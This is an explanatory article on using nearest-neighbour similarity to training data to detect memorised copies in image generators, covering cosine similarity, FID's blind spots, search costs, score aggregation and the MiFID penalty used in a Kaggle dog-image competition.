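# Nearest-neighbour distance to training data as a test for memorisation in generated images

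## What is memorisation in an image generator, and why look for the closest training image?

An image generator is a neural network that learns from a collection of existing pictures, its training set, and then produces pictures of its own. Sometimes it reproduces a particular training picture, or a recognisable part of one, rather than only what the training pictures have in common. Researchers call this memorisation. To check for it, they usually find the training picture that most resembles each generated picture and measure how alike the two are. If they are very close, the generated picture counts as a copy.

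*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks. One turns random numbers into images, and the other estimates whether an image came from the training data or from the first network. Training adjusts the first network so that the second makes more mistakes. Diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, are trained to predict the noise that researchers have added to training images. They can then generate an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step.

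An image generator is trained on a finite set of images, but its makers want pictures from the far larger population that the set samples. In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) explain that a generator that fitted this population perfectly would produce images no closer to the training images than a fresh real image would be. Some resemblance can therefore occur without copying, just as two strangers' photographs of a golden retriever on a lawn look alike. But Bai and colleagues found that a GAN's output moved closer to the training images as training went on, and they cite a proof that the distribution a GAN learns eventually either diverges or settles on the training set.

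How much a generator copies depends heavily on how many images it learned from. In *The Null Is the Hard Part*, Majhi and Bagchi (2026) trained small diffusion models on subsets of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs, and drew 500 images from each model. With 100 training images, 483 of the 500 were copies. The count fell to 103 with 500 training images, 2 with 1,000, and zero with 2,000 or more. Training the 1,000-image model for three times as long raised its count from 2 to 24. The count includes only near-exact pixel matches, so a zero does not rule out looser copying.

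A generator trained on a very large dataset can still copy from it. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2022) reports copying by Stable Diffusion, which was trained on more than two billion images. The researchers generated images from 9,000 captions in the training data and compared each one with 12 million of the training images. About 170 of the generated images, or 1.88%, were in the range of similarity to a training image where the researchers saw a significant amount of copying. Repetition in the training data seems to be part of the reason, since the training images behind these close matches appeared 34 times each on average, against about 12 times for a typical image. The true rate is probably higher than 1.88%, because the search covered less than 0.6% of the training data.

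### What counts as a copy

The clearest case of memorisation is a verbatim copy, a generated image that matches one training image almost pixel for pixel. For example, someone might type in the caption of a press photograph and get the photograph back, with the same pose, background and crop. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) defines memorisation formally, using a measure of distance between images and a small number δ. A generator has memorised a training image if someone can get it to produce an image within δ of that training image, and no more than k images in the training set lie within δ of that training image. The paper describes its notion of extraction as intentionally conservative compared with the privacy worries people might have.

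A template copy repeats a layout or object that several training images share, while other details vary. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, gives an example from online shopping. A shop publishes the same photograph of a furnished room many times, changing only the colour of the carpet, and the generator returns the same room and furniture with a carpet of another shade. The makers of Stable Diffusion 2 removed duplicate images before training, and Webster extracted only 4 exact copies from it, compared with 71 from version 1. Template copies fell by much less, from 45 to 21. Webster explains that the carpet pictures are not duplicates in the ordinary sense, because one region differs between them, but they probably are duplicates once that region is masked out.

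In a partial copy, only a region of the generated image comes from a training image. Somepalli and colleagues noticed that when a prompt for Stable Diffusion contained the words "Canvas Wall Art Print", about one image in five showed the same sofa, which they traced to the training data. The picture on the wall above it changed with the prompt. They count an object as copied if it appears identically in a training image, apart from small changes such as a flip or a shift in colour. They focused on objects because intellectual property disputes are likely to concern them, and left out style as too subjective.

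These categories are not sharply defined. Many researchers use only two, pixel-level memorisation for near-identical images and reconstructive or object-level memorisation for recognisable objects, and Kriplani, Pham and colleagues (2025) point out in *SolidMark* that neither has a precise mathematical definition. In *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) say the same of template copies, and add that the category mixes harmless cases with serious ones. Repeating a common background pattern does little damage, but repeating a copyrighted object in a small corner of the image may do a lot. Somepalli and colleagues allow that some replication may be acceptable or even desirable, and leave readers to decide what is acceptable.

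A test for memorisation in a text-to-image model should search the whole training set, because generators often copy a training image other than the one whose caption was used as the prompt. Comparing each generated image only with the one that belongs to its caption would take much less computation but would miss these copies. In the close matches that Somepalli and colleagues collected, no generated image matched the picture whose caption they had used. The prompt set used in *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) has a separate category for such cases. Di and colleagues generated 20 images from each of 500 prompts already known to cause copying, and found that a single prompt could lead to copies of as many as 17 different training images.

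### Why a good quality score does not settle it

In most of machine learning, memorisation is easy to detect. A classifier that has merely stored its training examples does badly on held-out images, which are real images from the same source as the training set but not used in training. This check does not work for generators. Bai and colleagues note that a generator that produces only near-duplicates of its training data can still do well on the common quality scores, even when researchers compute those scores against held-out images.

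Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, consider a lookup table that stores training images and returns them. Its pictures look convincing, but it assigns very low probability to images outside the table, so it scores badly when researchers measure how probable it makes unseen images. However, as Bai, Raffel and Lin (2021) explain in *On Training Sample Memorization*, a GAN doesn't provide these probabilities. Researchers have to judge it by its pictures instead.

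The standard metric for generated images is FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). FID compares a batch of generated images with a batch of real ones after an image-recognition network called Inception has turned each image into a list of numbers. It measures how much the two batches differ in the averages of these numbers and in how the numbers vary together, and a lower score is better. It never compares individual generated images with individual training images, and stored training images score very well because they are real images.

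Gulrajani, Raffel and Metz (2020), in *Towards GAN Benchmarks Which Require Generalization*, measured how well stored training images score against trained GANs. On CIFAR-10, a trained GAN had an FID of 38.6 against held-out test images, while the training set itself scored 5.63 (lower is better). On small versions of ImageNet photographs, a program needed to store only 1,024 images to beat a well-trained GAN. Those GANs are weak by present standards, which exaggerates the gap, but the underlying problem is general. If a score is computed from m generated images, a program that picks at random from m² good stored images will more often than not return m different ones, so the score cannot reliably distinguish it from a generator with unlimited variety. The paper proposes a score that uses 25 million generated images, on which a GAN beat the stored training set, 12.97 to 14.62 (again, lower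 is better).

More recently, *A Calibrated Memorization Index (MI) for Detecting Training Data Leakage* (2026) showed the same effect in medical scans. FID improved as researchers added more copied training images to sets of MRI scans. Choosing models by FID alone can therefore favour those that copy. Some researchers now report a separate memorisation measure alongside FID, and others combine the two, as in MiFID, which multiplies FID by a penalty when generated images are too close to the training set on average.

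Whether copying training images is a failure depends on what people want the generator for. Gulrajani and colleagues say that if the aim is, for instance, to work out the pose of an object in a photograph, a model that stores its training set may be a perfectly good solution.

### From a figure to a number

Researchers checked for copies by eye before they measured anything. In the first GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues printed rows of generated digits, faces and small photographs, with a column on the right showing the nearest training example to the sample beside it. The caption says this was "to demonstrate that the model has not memorized the training set". *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures* (2018) describes this comparison as the traditional way to detect overfitting, and *ROMS-IMLE* (2026) still bases its argument against memorisation on samples that look different from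 their nearest neighbours.

A figure like this has room for a few dozen samples, so if a generator copies one time in a hundred, the figure will usually contain no copies. The comparison also depends on how the researchers picked the neighbour. If the search returns the wrong training image, the reader sees two different pictures side by side and concludes that the generated one is new.

Early searches measured distance between raw pixels, comparing two images position by position and adding up the squared differences. Theis and colleagues showed that this measure can fail when an image is shifted slightly. They cropped a 28-pixel square from the top left corner of each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, then made three more sets of crops, each one pixel further down and to the right. The crops looked almost identical, yet in their example a shift of two pixels was enough to make the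 search return a different training image. If a photograph of a striped shirt is moved by the width of one stripe, every light pixel lands on a dark one, so the pixel distance is very large although a person would see the same shirt. A generator that stored its training images and returned them slightly shifted would therefore pass the test. Theis and colleagues expected the problem to get worse with a larger training set, since it contains more wrong neighbours. They recommended using distances closer to human perception and showing more than one neighbour.

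They also pointed out that a model can overfit without any of its samples being close to a training image, for example by producing only a small fraction of all plausible images. A search for close matches finds only overfitting that consists of copies, and a better distance will not fix this.

Two changes followed at different times. One was to average the distance over many samples. In *Generator Reversal* (2017), the mean pixel distance from generated handwritten digits to their nearest training digits was 4.56 for one model and 4.26 for another. The researchers treated these distances as equal and concluded that the new model did not simply overfit. This is weak evidence, because two models that copy equally often would also have equal mean distances.

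The other change was to stop comparing pixels. *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (2017) calls pixel distance on CIFAR-10 "not informative" and replaces it with distance between the features of an image classifier. In *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020), the familiar figure shows neighbours found using Inception's features, and the search allowed for mirror images because the researchers had randomly flipped pictures during training. Somepalli and colleagues combined both changes at scale. They computed a best-match score for every generated image and plotted the scores beside those of training images matched against the rest of the training set.

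### The terms of the test

An encoder is a network that turns an image into an embedding, a vector of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers. All the embeddings an encoder can produce lie in its feature space. A good encoder gives the shifted shirt nearly the same embedding as the original. Researchers usually compare two embeddings by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them, which runs from -1 to 1 and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. A generated image's nearest-neighbour similarity is its highest cosine similarity to any training image.

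Researchers call a pair of images a copy if that number is above a set threshold. This method misses real copies that score below the threshold and raises false alarms for images that copy nothing but score above it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. The choice of threshold varies even among researchers who use the same encoder, SSCD, which was trained to recognise edited copies of an image. Somepalli and colleagues looked for copies above 0.5. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* uses 0.7, and *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) uses 0.85. An image that scores 0.6 against its nearest neighbour is therefore a copy under the lowest threshold but not under the other two.

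People who build and evaluate generators also use held-out images, which are real images left out of training, as a baseline. *Generative Modeling via Drifting* (2026) reports an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.850 between its generated images and the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, using the encoder CLIP. Held-out ImageNet photographs averaged 0.890, so the generated images were, if anything, further from the training data than new photographs are. This is good evidence against widespread copying but not against rare copying, because if one generated image in a hundred were an exact copy, the average would rise by only about 0.0015.

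Copyright is the second reason people run the test. Users of a generator do not know when its output copies someone else's picture. Chen, Liu and Xu (2024), in *Towards Memorization-Free Diffusion Models*, warn of litigation against both users and companies, and cite a lawsuit that describes Stable Diffusion as a collage tool built on the work of millions of artists. For copyright, a single copy can matter whatever the average distance between generated images and the training data.

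Hospitals and medical researchers worry about patient privacy. Kriplani and colleagues note that commonly used image collections contain clinical pictures of real people, and researchers also deliberately train generators on medical images, hoping to share synthetic pictures where they could not share the originals. The checks for memorisation in this field can be small. The blastocyst study, which generated pictures of human embryos, compared 50 random images per model and setting with the training set and concluded that the models had not memorised it. A model that copied one time in a hundred would produce no copies in 50 images about 60% of the time. *TraceDiffusion* (2026), a study of private data sharing that covers celebrity faces and chest X-rays, generated one image from each of five face photographs, retrieved the five closest training images under five different measures, and found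 no near-duplicates when the results were inspected by eye.

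## How is the test computed, and what does cosine similarity gain?

Researchers still rely on nearest-neighbour similarity to decide which generated images are copies. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) computes it with SSCD, treats the results as ground truth, and trains another detector on them. Any mistake in the test would therefore carry over to the detector.

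### The steps, worked by hand

Researchers first run all the training and generated images through an encoder such as SSCD, which produces 512 numbers for each image. 10,000 generated images therefore become a table with 10,000 rows and 512 columns, and the training images become another table with 512 columns.

Next they scale each row to length 1. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so (3, 4, 0) has length 5, and dividing it by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8, 0). The reason lies in the formula for the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

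cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The dot product is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products. If both lengths are 1, the cosine similarity equals the dot product.

A matrix multiplication takes the dot product of every generated row with every training row. The result has one row for each generated image and one column for each training image. The largest entry in a row is that generated image's nearest-neighbour similarity, and its column identifies the nearest training image.

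Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per image, and a generated image had the embedding g = (0.6, 0.8, 0). With three training images, the row of the grid for g looks like this:

| Training image | Embedding | Calculation | Cosine similarity to g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.6×0.8 + 0.8×0.6 + 0×0 | 0.96 |
| B | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0.6×0 + 0.8×0.6 + 0×0.8 | 0.48 |
| C | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6×1 + 0.8×0 + 0×0 | 0.60 |

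The nearest training image is A, with a similarity of 0.96, or an angle of about 16 degrees. Skipping the scaling step can change which image is nearest. If the encoder's raw output for C were (2, 0, 0), its dot product with g would be 1.2, and the search would return C instead of A.

Someone then compares the generated image with A by eye, because the score alone does not show whether the whole picture matches, only a sofa matches, or the two are just similar scenes. The last step is to apply the threshold. The thresholds in use for SSCD run from 0.5 to 0.85, so a score of 0.96 counts as a copy under any of them.

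In practice, researchers often inspect images before setting a threshold. Embryo images all look much alike, so *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* chose its own threshold instead of the 0.6 used in earlier work on more varied images. It measured the SSCD scores of altered real embryo images against the training set, compared generated images at various scores with their closest real counterparts, and settled on 0.85.

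Some papers write the same quantity as a distance, so a low value means high similarity. In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai and colleagues define it as the smallest value of 1 minus the cosine similarity over the training set, which is 0.04 for g.

### What the fixed scale gains, and where it stops helping

In *On Training Sample Memorization*, Bai and colleagues give two reasons for choosing cosine similarity. They were running a competition with hundreds of submissions a day, and cosine similarity is fast because programmers have spent decades optimising the matrix multiplication it uses. It is also bounded, so people can understand a score and compare it with others.

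Cosine similarity has a fixed, bounded scale, so researchers can read scores one at a time and pick out a suspicious pair without first computing statistics for the whole set. If a generated image lies at a Euclidean distance of 14 from its nearest training image, they can't tell whether that is close without knowing how large the encoder's numbers usually are.

However, only the ends of the scale are fixed, and the meaning of a score in between depends on the encoder. Under CLIP, held-out ImageNet photographs had an average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.890 in the drifting-model study, so a score of 0.89 is typical for a new photograph. Under SSCD, an image with that score would count as a copy at every threshold mentioned above.

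The right threshold also depends on the kind of image, even with a single encoder, so a threshold taken from one kind will probably need refitting for another. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large public dataset of general web images, found that most SSCD scores lay below about 0.5 and belonged to different images, while a long tail of near-duplicates stretched towards 1. A threshold of 0.75 suits scores like these, but thresholds for ordinary pictures can fail on medical scans. In *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models*, Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) had three people label 8,780 pairs of brain scans, one real and one generated in each, as unrelated, near-duplicates or exact duplicates. SSCD with previously published thresholds for ordinary pictures classified nearly every pair as an exact duplicate, although fewer than one in twenty was. Fitting new thresholds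 on similar scans raised the average F1 score over the three categories, which penalises both misses and false alarms, from about 3% to 66%.

Scaling also discards the length of each vector. The raw outputs (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (3, 4, 0) become identical, so if an encoder responds to the same features in two images but five times as strongly in one, the test treats them as a perfect match. This matters little when the encoder's makers designed it for cosine similarity. SSCD is such an encoder, as *Vector search with small radiuses* (2024) explains, and its training included a term that pushes apart non-matching images that would otherwise sit close together. In *The Faiss library*, Douze, Johnson and colleagues (2024) call the general principle an "embedding contract". The makers of an encoder train it so that a particular distance suits the task, and the search should then use that distance.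 An encoder trained to classify photographs has no such contract, so using cosine similarity with it is just a convention.

With many encoders, cosine similarity falls between 0 and 1, which is only half of its full range of -1 to 1. For example, the Inception features used to compute FID are averages of non-negative numbers, so the dot product of two feature vectors cannot be negative. Two quite different photographs can score well above 0 because both have positive values in some of the same entries. Someone who takes 0 to mean "nothing in common" will overestimate how alike such images are.

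### Why Euclidean distance finds the same neighbours

Cosine similarity might seem to find different neighbours from ordinary straight-line distance. Once every vector has length 1, it does not. Expanding the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors gives

|a − b|² = |a|² + |b|² − 2(a · b)

If both lengths are 1, the first two terms add up to 2 and the dot product is the cosine, so

|a − b|² = 2(1 − cos(a, b))

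The right-hand side falls as the cosine rises, so the training image with the highest cosine similarity always has the smallest Euclidean distance. In the example above, the squared distances from g to A, B and C are 0.08, 1.04 and 0.80, so the order from nearest to furthest is A, C, B under either measure. Thresholds also convert. A cosine similarity of at least 0.5 is equivalent to a squared distance of at most 1, and a cosine of at least 0.75 to a squared distance of at most 0.5.

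Faiss, an open-source library for searching large collections of vectors, finds cosine neighbours with its Euclidean search if the user first scales the vectors to length 1. *Vector search with small radiuses* compares SSCD embeddings by squared Euclidean distance, since they already have length 1.

Choosing between cosine and Euclidean distance therefore means choosing whether to scale the vectors to unit length. If the encoder's raw output for A were three times as long, (2.4, 1.8, 0), its cosine similarity to g would still be 0.96, but its squared Euclidean distance would be 4.24, compared with 0.80 for C. An unscaled Euclidean search would then return C.

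### What the computation costs

*On Training Sample Memorization* describes a typical small case, with 10,000 generated images and 20,579 training images, which make about 206 million pairs. Each Inception embedding has 2,048 numbers, so comparing one pair takes 2,048 multiplications and about as many additions. Comparing all the pairs takes roughly 840 billion operations, which a modern graphics card does in about a second.

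Older ways of comparing images, such as the Structural Similarity Index (SSIM), take much longer because they need both images at once. SSIM compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images patch by patch, and repeats this for every pair. An encoder processes each image once, which takes 30,579 runs in this example, and the remaining 206 million comparisons are simple arithmetic.

Scardace and colleagues measured the difference on a workstation with one consumer graphics card. They had trained an encoder, DeepSSIM++, so that the cosine similarity of two embeddings approximates the SSIM of the two scans. These are their times for about 200 million pairs:

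| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| SSIM, single process | nearly 48 hours |
| SSIM, multiple processes | about 7 hours |
| SSIM, graphics card | about 90 minutes |
| DeepSSIM++, including computing the embeddings | about 5 seconds |
| DeepSSIM++, embeddings already computed | under 1 second |

The encoder was about a thousand times faster than SSIM on the same card. It spent most of its five seconds computing the embeddings, and researchers can save the training set's embeddings to reuse in every later test.

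The speed does not come from cosine similarity alone. The expansion of the squared distance above holds for vectors of any length, so a computer can also get Euclidean distances from a matrix multiplication, even between raw pixels. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports a pixel-distance search that compared about a million generated images with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, or about 52 billion pairs. Embeddings allow similarly fast comparisons that also tolerate shifts and crops, where pixel distance fails.

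Exact search remains practical well beyond these sizes. Douze and colleagues report that a graphics card took about 37 seconds to find the nearest neighbours of a million 96-number vectors among themselves by brute force, which meant comparing a trillion pairs. In *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai and colleagues ran an exact search at every generator update during training to reject near-copies. Training took about twice as long, which they considered tolerable.

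### Searching a web-scale training set

Stable Diffusion was trained on more than two billion images. Comparing 10,000 generated images with two billion SSCD embeddings takes about 2×10^16 operations, or half an hour on a GPU that performs ten trillion operations a second. Getting the embeddings is harder, because it requires downloading and encoding two billion images and storing about 4 terabytes of embeddings. This helps explain why Somepalli and colleagues searched only 12 million images.

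Removing duplicates from the training set takes much more computation, because it compares the training images with each other. At the same speed, checking every pair among two billion images would take more than six years. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), which describes a large image generator, calls direct comparison infeasible at web scale. The generator's makers divided SSCD's feature space into 16,000 clusters, searched for near-duplicates only within each cluster, and removed about 20% of the images. Two near-duplicates in different clusters would both have stayed.

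Searches for copies can use the same shortcut. Douze and colleagues describe an inverted-file index, in which the software sorts the stored vectors into clusters in advance. For each new vector, it searches only the clusters whose centres are nearest. With N stored vectors in K clusters of equal size, searching P clusters takes K + P×N/K comparisons. For 100 million vectors, 100,000 clusters and 100 clusters searched, that is 200,000 comparisons instead of 100 million. Other indexes link each vector to its neighbours and search by following the links. Many also compress the vectors. Douze and colleagues describe an index that stores 1.5 trillion vectors at 54 bytes each and answers a query in about a second.

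All of these methods can miss the true nearest neighbour. Recall for a single nearest neighbour is the share of searches that return the right one. Searching at higher recall takes longer, and the extra time grows with the collection. In tests with up to a billion vectors, Douze and colleagues found that search time rose with the number of vectors, N, roughly as N^0.34 for 90% recall and N^0.45 for 99%. A collection a thousand times larger would take about 10 times as long to search at 90% recall and 22 times as long at 99%.

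An index with high average recall can still fail completely on some queries. Loh and Lee (2026), in *Per-Query Recall Guarantees for Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Dynamic Vector Databases*, cite an index that found nine of the ten nearest neighbours on average, but none of the ten for 4.8% of queries. In their own tests, indexes tuned to an average recall of 0.99 still missed at least one of the ten for 5.8% to 7.3% of queries. That share rose to between 19.9% and 98.4% when the queries were unlike the stored data, such as text used to search for images. Generated images resemble the stored training images much more than text does, so the share in a memorisation test is probably nearer the lower range. Loh and Lee name copy detection as a task where missing even one neighbour is an error.

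Skipping clusters can lower the score but can't raise it, because the highest similarity among some of the training images is never greater than the highest among all of them. If the index never opens the cluster that holds A in the example above, the search returns C, and the score drops from 0.96 to 0.60. Compressed vectors can distort scores either way, but recomputing the final similarities from the full vectors removes that problem. An approximate search, like a search of only part of the training set, can therefore miss copies but doesn't create false alarms. Verbatim copies are less likely to be missed than looser ones, because a very close neighbour usually sits in the same cluster as the generated image or in one next to it.

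Chen and colleagues wanted the nearest SSCD neighbour in LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion web images, but the search system available to them used CLIP embeddings. For each generated picture, they retrieved the 1,000 closest images under CLIP, computed SSCD similarities for those, and kept the highest. They describe this as an approximation. It misses any strong SSCD match that CLIP ranks outside the top 1,000, which could well happen with partial copies, where a copied object appears in an otherwise different scene.

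Loh and Lee propose a search with a guarantee for each query. Their index first computes exact distances to a few likely vectors. It then uses very short codes to rule out vectors that are almost certainly further away than the best ones found so far, and computes exact distances only for the rest. Their method took 2.5 times as long per query as a popular approximate index, but was about 26 times faster than an exhaustive search when many queries ran together. A precaution that takes less computation is to run an exact search for a few hundred of the generated images and count how often the approximate search returned the same neighbour.

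### From thousands of scores to one

The search gives one score for each generated image, and researchers combine these scores into a single figure for the generator. How they combine them can determine whether copying shows up at all. The table below covers five hypothetical generators that each produced 10,000 images. Every copy has a similarity of 0.98 and every other image 0.65. Real scores are spread out, but the same effects occur.

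| Generator | Mean | 95th percentile | Maximum | Images above 0.9 | Training images copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No copies | 0.650 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 copies, all of different images | 0.652 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 50 | 50 |
| 50 copies of one image | 0.652 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 50 | 1 |
| 600 copies, all of different images | 0.670 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 600 | 600 |
| 6,000 copies, all of different images | 0.848 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

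Rare copies barely change the mean, as with the ImageNet averages under CLIP. If 50 of 10,000 images are near-copies at a distance of 0.02 and the rest are at 0.35, the mean is (50×0.02 + 9,950×0.35) / 10,000 = 0.348. A generator that made no copies could easily have the same mean if its pictures were slightly more typical.

The 95th percentile is the score that 5% of the images exceed, regardless of how far they exceed it. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPAN*, call it the replication score and argue that looking only at the most similar images captures the worst copying. But in the table, it is the same for no copies as for 50, and the same for 600 copies as for 6,000.

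This also happens with real generators. Kriplani and colleagues illustrate a case where a fall in copying was clear at the 96th percentile, but the 95th percentile did not change. Chen and colleagues had already warned that this measure could miss a few very high scores, and their results include a similar example. They tested a method that reduces copying by randomising the text that guides Stable Diffusion. The 95th percentile was 0.91 with and without the method, while the share of images above 0.5 fell from 44.85% to 42.75%. The maximum rose slightly, from 0.93 to 0.94.

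A change in the 95th percentile is also hard to translate into a number of copies. Xu and colleagues retrained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 10,000 images, and adding noise to the captions reduced their replication score from 0.615 to 0.434. If the threshold is 0.5, more than 5% of the images were copies before the change and fewer than 5%, possibly none, were copies afterwards. Similarly, the 28.78% average cut in replication they report for their method is a cut in the score, which doesn't imply 28.78% fewer copies.

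The maximum similarity shows whether at least one image came very close to the training data, which can be what matters in a copyright dispute. But Kriplani and colleagues note that a single outlier can determine it. It also tends to rise with the number of images generated, so comparing two generators' maximums is fair only if the samples are the same size.

Kriplani and colleagues prefer to count the images that score above a threshold, and recommend using several thresholds. A single threshold can miss images that score just below it, as results from Chen and colleagues' method for preventing copies show. While an image is forming, the method checks its similarity to the nearest training image and steers it away if the similarity is too high. With the standard setting, no images scored above 0.5, compared with 44.85% without the method, but 7.07% scored above 0.4, with a maximum of 0.47.

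Some researchers count prompts instead of images. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* generates 20 images from each prompt and counts the prompt as memorised if any of them scores above 0.7 against the prompt's training image. This suits the question of whether a prompt can produce a copy, but it gives much higher figures than counting images would. If a prompt produced a copy 5% of the time, a set of 20 images would include at least one copy about 64% of the time.

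None of these measures distinguishes 50 copies of one photograph from copies of 50 different photographs. The risk is the same for someone who uses the generator, but very different for the people in the pictures. Scardace and colleagues describe two scores that separate these cases, the share of generated images that match a training image and the number of different training images among the matches. Both come from the same grid of similarities, with a row for each generated image and a column for each training image. Researchers look for high values along the rows for the first score and down the columns for the second.

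The number of different training images found to be copied depends on how many images researchers generate. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, researchers generated 65,536 images from each of 16 diffusion models and found copies of 1,280 different CIFAR-10 training images, about 2.5% of the set. CIFAR-10 contains many duplicates, and the researchers counted duplicates of the same image only once. Generating more images could only raise the total, so the models had memorised at least 1,280 images.

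## What happened when the test policed a public competition?

A mean nearest-neighbour distance changes little when copies are rare, but it should detect a generator that copies nearly everything. In 2019 the organisers of a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning contests, used it for this purpose. They gave participants 20,579 ImageNet photographs of dogs from 120 breeds and asked for programs to generate new ones. In *On Training Sample Memorization*, Bai and colleagues report that over two months 924 teams made 11,192 submissions, each containing 10,000 images of 64×64 pixels.

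*Dog Image Generation Competition on Kaggle* (2019) explains that participants submitted code, which ran on Kaggle. Each program had nine hours on one graphics card, with no internet access and no way to load a partly trained network from an earlier run. These rules kept out extra dog photographs and networks trained elsewhere, but every program still had access to the 20,579 photographs it needed for training.

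The organisers wanted to rank entries by FID, which gives good scores to copies of training images. With $2,000 for each of the top five teams and medals for the top 100, they expected some participants to submit training photographs, so they multiplied FID by a penalty for images too close to the training set.

### MiFID term by term

The result is MiFID, the Memorization-Informed Fréchet Inception Distance:

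MiFID = m × FID

A lower FID is better, so a large m hurts. The penalty m depends on the memorisation distance s, which is the average cosine distance from each generated image to its nearest training image:

s = average over generated images g of [ minimum over training images t of (1 − |g · t| / (|g| |t|)) ]

If s is below a threshold τ, then m = 1/(s + ε). Otherwise m = 1, so MiFID equals FID. The constant ε is much smaller than 1 and prevents division by zero when every generated image is an exact copy. The threshold τ applies to the average over a whole submission, whereas the SSCD thresholds apply to single pairs of images.

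Bai and colleagues describe the cosine as "signed", but the absolute-value bars around g · t in their formula remove the sign. This makes no difference with Inception, because its features are never negative. Some encoders do produce negative features. With one of those, a generated image whose embedding pointed in exactly the opposite direction from a training image's would have a distance of 0 instead of 2, and would count as a perfect copy. Dropping the bars avoids this problem.

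Suppose that τ is 0.1, ε is 0.01, and a generator has an FID of 40. Its MiFID then depends on the memorisation distance as follows:

| Memorisation distance s | Penalty m | MiFID |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (every image is an exact copy) | 100 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 16.7 | 667 |
| 0.08 | 11.1 | 444 |
| 0.099 | 9.2 | 367 |
| 0.101 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 40 |

MiFID drops from 367 to 40 as the distance rises from 0.099 to 0.101. A generator at 0.101 would rank ahead of the one at 0.099 even if its FID were 300, which would mean far worse pictures. The jump makes sense for removing cheats from a ranking, provided that honest and cheating entries form two separate groups with few entries in between. It makes much less sense for comparing honest generators, because retraining one near the threshold could change its score ninefold. Bai and colleagues recommend MiFID as a screening tool for competitions, not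 as a general replacement for FID.

Because s is an average, a generator can also copy many training images without a penalty. For a later paper on CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues used Inception features to measure the distance from each training image to its nearest neighbour in the training set, and found an average of 0.15. If a generator's original images lie at that distance from the training data and 3,000 of its 10,000 images are exact copies, s is 0.7 × 0.15 = 0.105. That is above a threshold of 0.1, so the generator receives no penalty.

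### MiFID in a software library

Many people who compute MiFID today will use existing code, such as torchmetrics, Lightning AI's library of evaluation measures. Its documentation page, *Memorization-Informed Frechet Inception Distance (MiFID)*, describes the metric as an improved variation of FID. The library divides FID by the average minimum cosine distance, which is the same as multiplying it by 1/s.

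The library's `cosine_distance_eps` setting, 0.1 by default, is the threshold τ, but its name is likely to make people who know the original formula mistake it for ε. If the distance is larger than this threshold, the library sets it to 1 and MiFID equals FID. Someone who entered 0.0001, thinking the setting was ε, would switch the penalty off for almost every generator. The documentation is also unclear about whether the distance is averaged over the generated images or the real ones. The two averages give different numbers, and only the one over the generated images measures how close the generator's output is to the training set.

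The example in the documentation shows how the penalty can go wrong. It compares two sets of 100 images of random noise, one brighter than the other, and gets a MiFID of 3,003. Lightning AI's *Frechet Inception Distance (FID)* gives a plain FID of 12.72 for the same kind of noise. The penalty must therefore have multiplied the score by roughly 240, which corresponds to an average distance of about 0.004, even though no image in the example copies another. The example uses only 64 of Inception's features instead of the usual 2,048, and pictures of noise are almost indistinguishable in that smaller space, so a threshold of 0.1 is meaningless there.

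Scores from older versions of the library should also be treated with some care. Lightning AI's *Changelog* records a May 2025 fix for an error that converted images to the wrong number format when people used MiFID with their own encoder.

### Choosing the encoder and the threshold

During the competition, participants saw a public score, which the organisers computed with Inception and the training photographs. The final ranking used a private score, based on a different network and a larger set of photographs that combined the ImageNet dogs with others participants had not received. The organisers kept this network and the larger set secret so that nobody could tune a generator to them.

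They picked the second network with cheating in mind. They took a subset of the submissions and roughly labelled each as honest or cheating, using clues from the competition. For each candidate network they then computed every submission's memorisation distance s and a quantity called the memorisation margin:

margin = minimum over τ of the sum, over all submissions, of (s − τ)²

NASNet, another network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, had the largest margin, so the organisers used it and its best threshold for the private score.

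Bai and colleagues wanted the network that best separates cheating from honest entries, but their formula doesn't use the labels. A sum of squared differences is smallest when τ is the mean of all the distances, so the margin is just the variance of the distances times the number of submissions. The formula therefore favours a network that spreads the submissions widely, whether or not the spread is related to cheating. Doubling every distance would quadruple a network's margin without separating the two groups any better. NASNet's distances did span about twice the range of Inception's.

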